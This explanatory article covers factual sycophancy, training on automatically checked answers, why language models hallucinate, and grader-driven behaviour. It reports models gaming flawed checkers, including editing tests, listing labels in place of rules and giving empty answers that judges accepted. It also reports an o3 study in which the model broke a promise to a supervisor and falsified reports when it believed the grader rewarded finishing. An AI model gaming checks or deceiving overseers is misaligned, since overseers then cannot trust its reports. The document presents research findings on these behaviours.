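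Researchers gave four leading models multiple-choice questions, along with a claim that a particular answer was right. The claim came from the user or was attributed to an expert, a textbook or a tool. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as reliable. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic when judged on the user's claims alone, but it also rejected most of the claims from sources described as reliable, including correct ones.

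Some of this difference could come from how strongly each model favours its original answer, but the same pattern appeared within individual models. Telling models to resist the user's mistaken beliefs also made them less responsive to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading models.

The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They identified 1,000 weights that contributed to the models giving in to users, and set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

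This suggests that sycophancy about facts is partly an excess of the useful ability to revise an answer in response to new information. A desire for approval seems to explain less of it than one might expect, since the models gave in about as often when the prompt said that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer. Human ratings may still be a cause, because training on them could have made the models too ready to accept what users tell them in any setting. The finding also doesn't cover every kind of sycophancy, as removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or support for a user's moral views.

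## Answers that can be checked, guessing and admitting ignorance

A program can grade some answers without a human rater. It can compare a number with a stored solution, run code against a set of tests, or check every step of a formal proof. Developers use these grades to train reasoning models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Raters and users can reward only what they like or believe, but the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If feedback can make a model more reliable, it should do so on tasks with answers that can be checked this way.

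### Reinforcing what worked

The model writes several attempts at each problem. A checker gives 1 to every attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the usual formula for comparing the attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

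Surface features matter much less here than they do with ratings. The answer to the kiwi problem is 190, so a polite, confident argument for 185 gets no reward. The model can also arrive at methods that no person demonstrated, because nobody has to write out a solution for it to copy.

Checkers still make mistakes. Those that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example when the model wrote "0.5" and the stored solution is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Tests for code tend instead to accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem someone meant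 to pose. A checker that tests only the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to produce a correct one.

The kind of mistake in the rewards matters more than the number of mistakes. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. In another, they planted a flaw that made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Random mistakes slow learning, but a flaw that a model can trigger at will lets it earn rewards through a surface feature of its answers, whether or not they are correct.

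Models also find accidental flaws in checkers. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to state a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the resulting labels were right. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule. In the terms of the falling-objects example, the task required EQUATION, but the checker also accepted LOOK-UP.

### New ability, or better use of what was there?

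Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training adds ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

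1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving each of them at least once. Training then raises its success rate to 80% on the first problem and cuts it to 0.01% on the second. The model's average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but with 256 attempts it now usually solves only one of the problems, whereas before training it almost always solved both.

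Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the researchers found at least one sound line of reasoning in the base model's answers to 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved. Training a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

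Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones. Even if they are right, the increase is valuable, because someone with 256 answers and no way to tell which is correct gains little from knowing that the correct one is probably among them.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seemed to support the same conclusion with a stranger result. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that did not favor right answers. Its score on 500 mathematics problems started at 49.4%. Giving rewards at random, as if by coin toss, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. For comparison, rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

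A habit that Qwen already had explains part of the result. It wrote its working as Python code on 65% of the problems, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers written this way above 90%. The algorithm limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and Shao and colleagues show that this limit can favour whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards contain no information. Most models from the OLMo and Llama families lacked a similarly useful habit and gained little or got worse.

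Contamination may be another part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations that could not have been in its corpus, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Correct rewards were also clearly better in Shao and colleagues' own test on 2025 competition questions, written after the models' training data ended. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

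Either way, a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore treats random rewards as a way to find out what a model could nearly do already. But none of these results rules out that correct rewards can add an ability.

### Longer and better-designed training

The formula for advantage suggests why ordinary training might fail to add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves provides no successful attempt to reinforce, yet these are the problems that require new abilities.

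Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this. They took a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, invented a programming language for it, and wrote new puzzles, so that no corpus could contain the solutions. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps. The model still almost never solved a whole puzzle, but it now did so often enough for training to continue with all-or-nothing rewards. Its success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 more steps, then jumped, and the model ended up solving all the test puzzles.

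This is good evidence that training on checked answers can produce an ability that was, for practical purposes, absent. No number of failures can prove that the probability of success was zero, and with enough attempts even random typing would produce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, if one exists. The new skill had limits: in related programming tasks, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of strategy.

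Training for longer may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, by concentrating on solutions that already work, and widens it only later. But longer training alone isn't enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended a run from 5 passes through the problems to 20. The single-attempt score on two difficult tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

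They attribute the fall to training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score and can only make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising the failures, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. The total can therefore fall despite real gains, though the base model may have missed some of the newly solved problems by bad luck.

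By late 2026, the dispute had become more about when the training adds ability than whether it does. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring before training how often a model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training will mostly make them more frequent. If it can do the steps but never puts them together, training can teach it to combine them, provided something first helps it succeed a few times. If it can't do the steps, it needs more instruction before rewards will help.

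Qu tested part of this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some could perform every step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement, because they never produced a complete solution for the checker to reward. After modest training on combined steps, the same kind of reinforcement produced large gains. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that rewards create abilities only when something else, such as search or new information, changes which solutions the model can reach. Sun and colleagues' partial credit fits both accounts.

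Evidence from studies of the models' internals is still mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented errors in arithmetic. These findings are compatible because a model could represent arithmetic errors as it did before while gaining new ways to organise a solution.

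### Facts that no reasoning can supply

Reasoning helps only when the answer can be worked out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

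"Hallucination" is the common term for a plausible false statement of this kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining makes some hallucination unavoidable for a base model, even if its corpus contains no errors. They expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone collects statements of people's birthdays, and a fifth of the statements concern a person who comes up only once. Then about a fifth of further statements will probably concern people who have not come up at all. The errors that the proof predicts therefore come from birthdays missing from the corpus, and the birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. The limit would apply even to a network that retained everything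 it processed. Real networks also tend to lose facts that recur too rarely, as the experiments with invented passages showed, so they should do worse.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. If N is only 1 million, the minimum error rate drops to about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

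The theorem is about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where a model can't infer one person's from another's. It applies only if each question has one correct answer that can be written only one way, and if questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. It therefore doesn't cover most of what people ask a chatbot. A capital city or a chemical formula usually appears many times in that text, and a model can sometimes infer a fact it has never processed.

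The condition on calibration matters most. For birthdays, δ compares how often the model produces the dates it gives a probability above 1/364 with how often those dates occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make the two frequencies match, because if the model gave these dates too much probability overall, slightly reducing all their probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is very poor at predicting text in which people state birthdays, so its δ is large. The result therefore rules out a base model that predicts its corpus well and never errs on such facts, but not a chatbot that answers what it can and otherwise admits ignorance.

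Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this bound, which did not include questions or admissions of ignorance, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no information once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one also assumes something about how probable those statements are.

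### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer containing false statements. Guessing can't lower a score under such rules, and even a randomly guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point.

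A penalty for errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × penalty

where p is the chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in each question and penalizing wrong answers in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination would have little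 influence beside them.

The argument applies to training even more directly than to tests. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a false answer. If one of eight attempts is a lucky guess, training reinforces it and discourages the other seven, including any that admitted ignorance. Developers can change the rewards, so this is a fault of a common design, not of checking itself. Kalai and colleagues make a mathematical argument about these incentives, but they don't measure experimentally how much hallucination the incentives cause.

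Penalties also work only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. The result covers only one old model and one type of question, but it fits the theory, since pretraining rewards accurate probabilities and post-training usually rewards something else.

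Teaching a model new facts may not help either. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on information new to it could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. Perhaps the model learns to give answers it has no stored basis for, and then does so on other questions too.

Tests can still penalize a model for declining to answer. Li's test of obscure facts counted Claude Opus 4.8's refusals as errors, so a developer who looked only at the score would have a reason to make the model guess.

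### Learning what the grader wants

A model can do what its developers want because they want it, or because the grader rewards it. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research told the motives apart by changing what a model had learned about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

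They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that everyone else shared them. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

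| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was much more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. The gap between these two cases also widened from the early version to the late one in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

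The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence compared with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The balance among the other three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. Two other models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests, also followed the grader more than their original versions did. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

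These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more about the models than their information about the grader. Still, the results point to a risk that a more accurate checker would not remove. Such a checker gives a model fewer false answers to exploit, but it still rewards working out how the checker scores answers. A model like the late version of o3 might admit ignorance when it expected a penalty for errors and guess when it expected none, though Højmark and colleagues did not test this. The stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose would even encourage this behaviour, because they reward a model for adapting its answers to the scoring rule, and people rarely state a scoring rule when they ask a question.

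### Questions without an answer key

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no stored solution, so developers have extended the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing by having another language model judge the answers. This brings back many of the problems of human ratings. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the same 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

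Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison, nine leading models provided about as much independent judgement as two. Models in training can also learn to exploit a judge. In one set of ten training runs on mathematics problems, five collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

A judge without an answer key can become less reliable as the answers get better. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, one such judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies the same standard to every proof, which may be another reason why AI has done better at proving theorems than at open-ended research.
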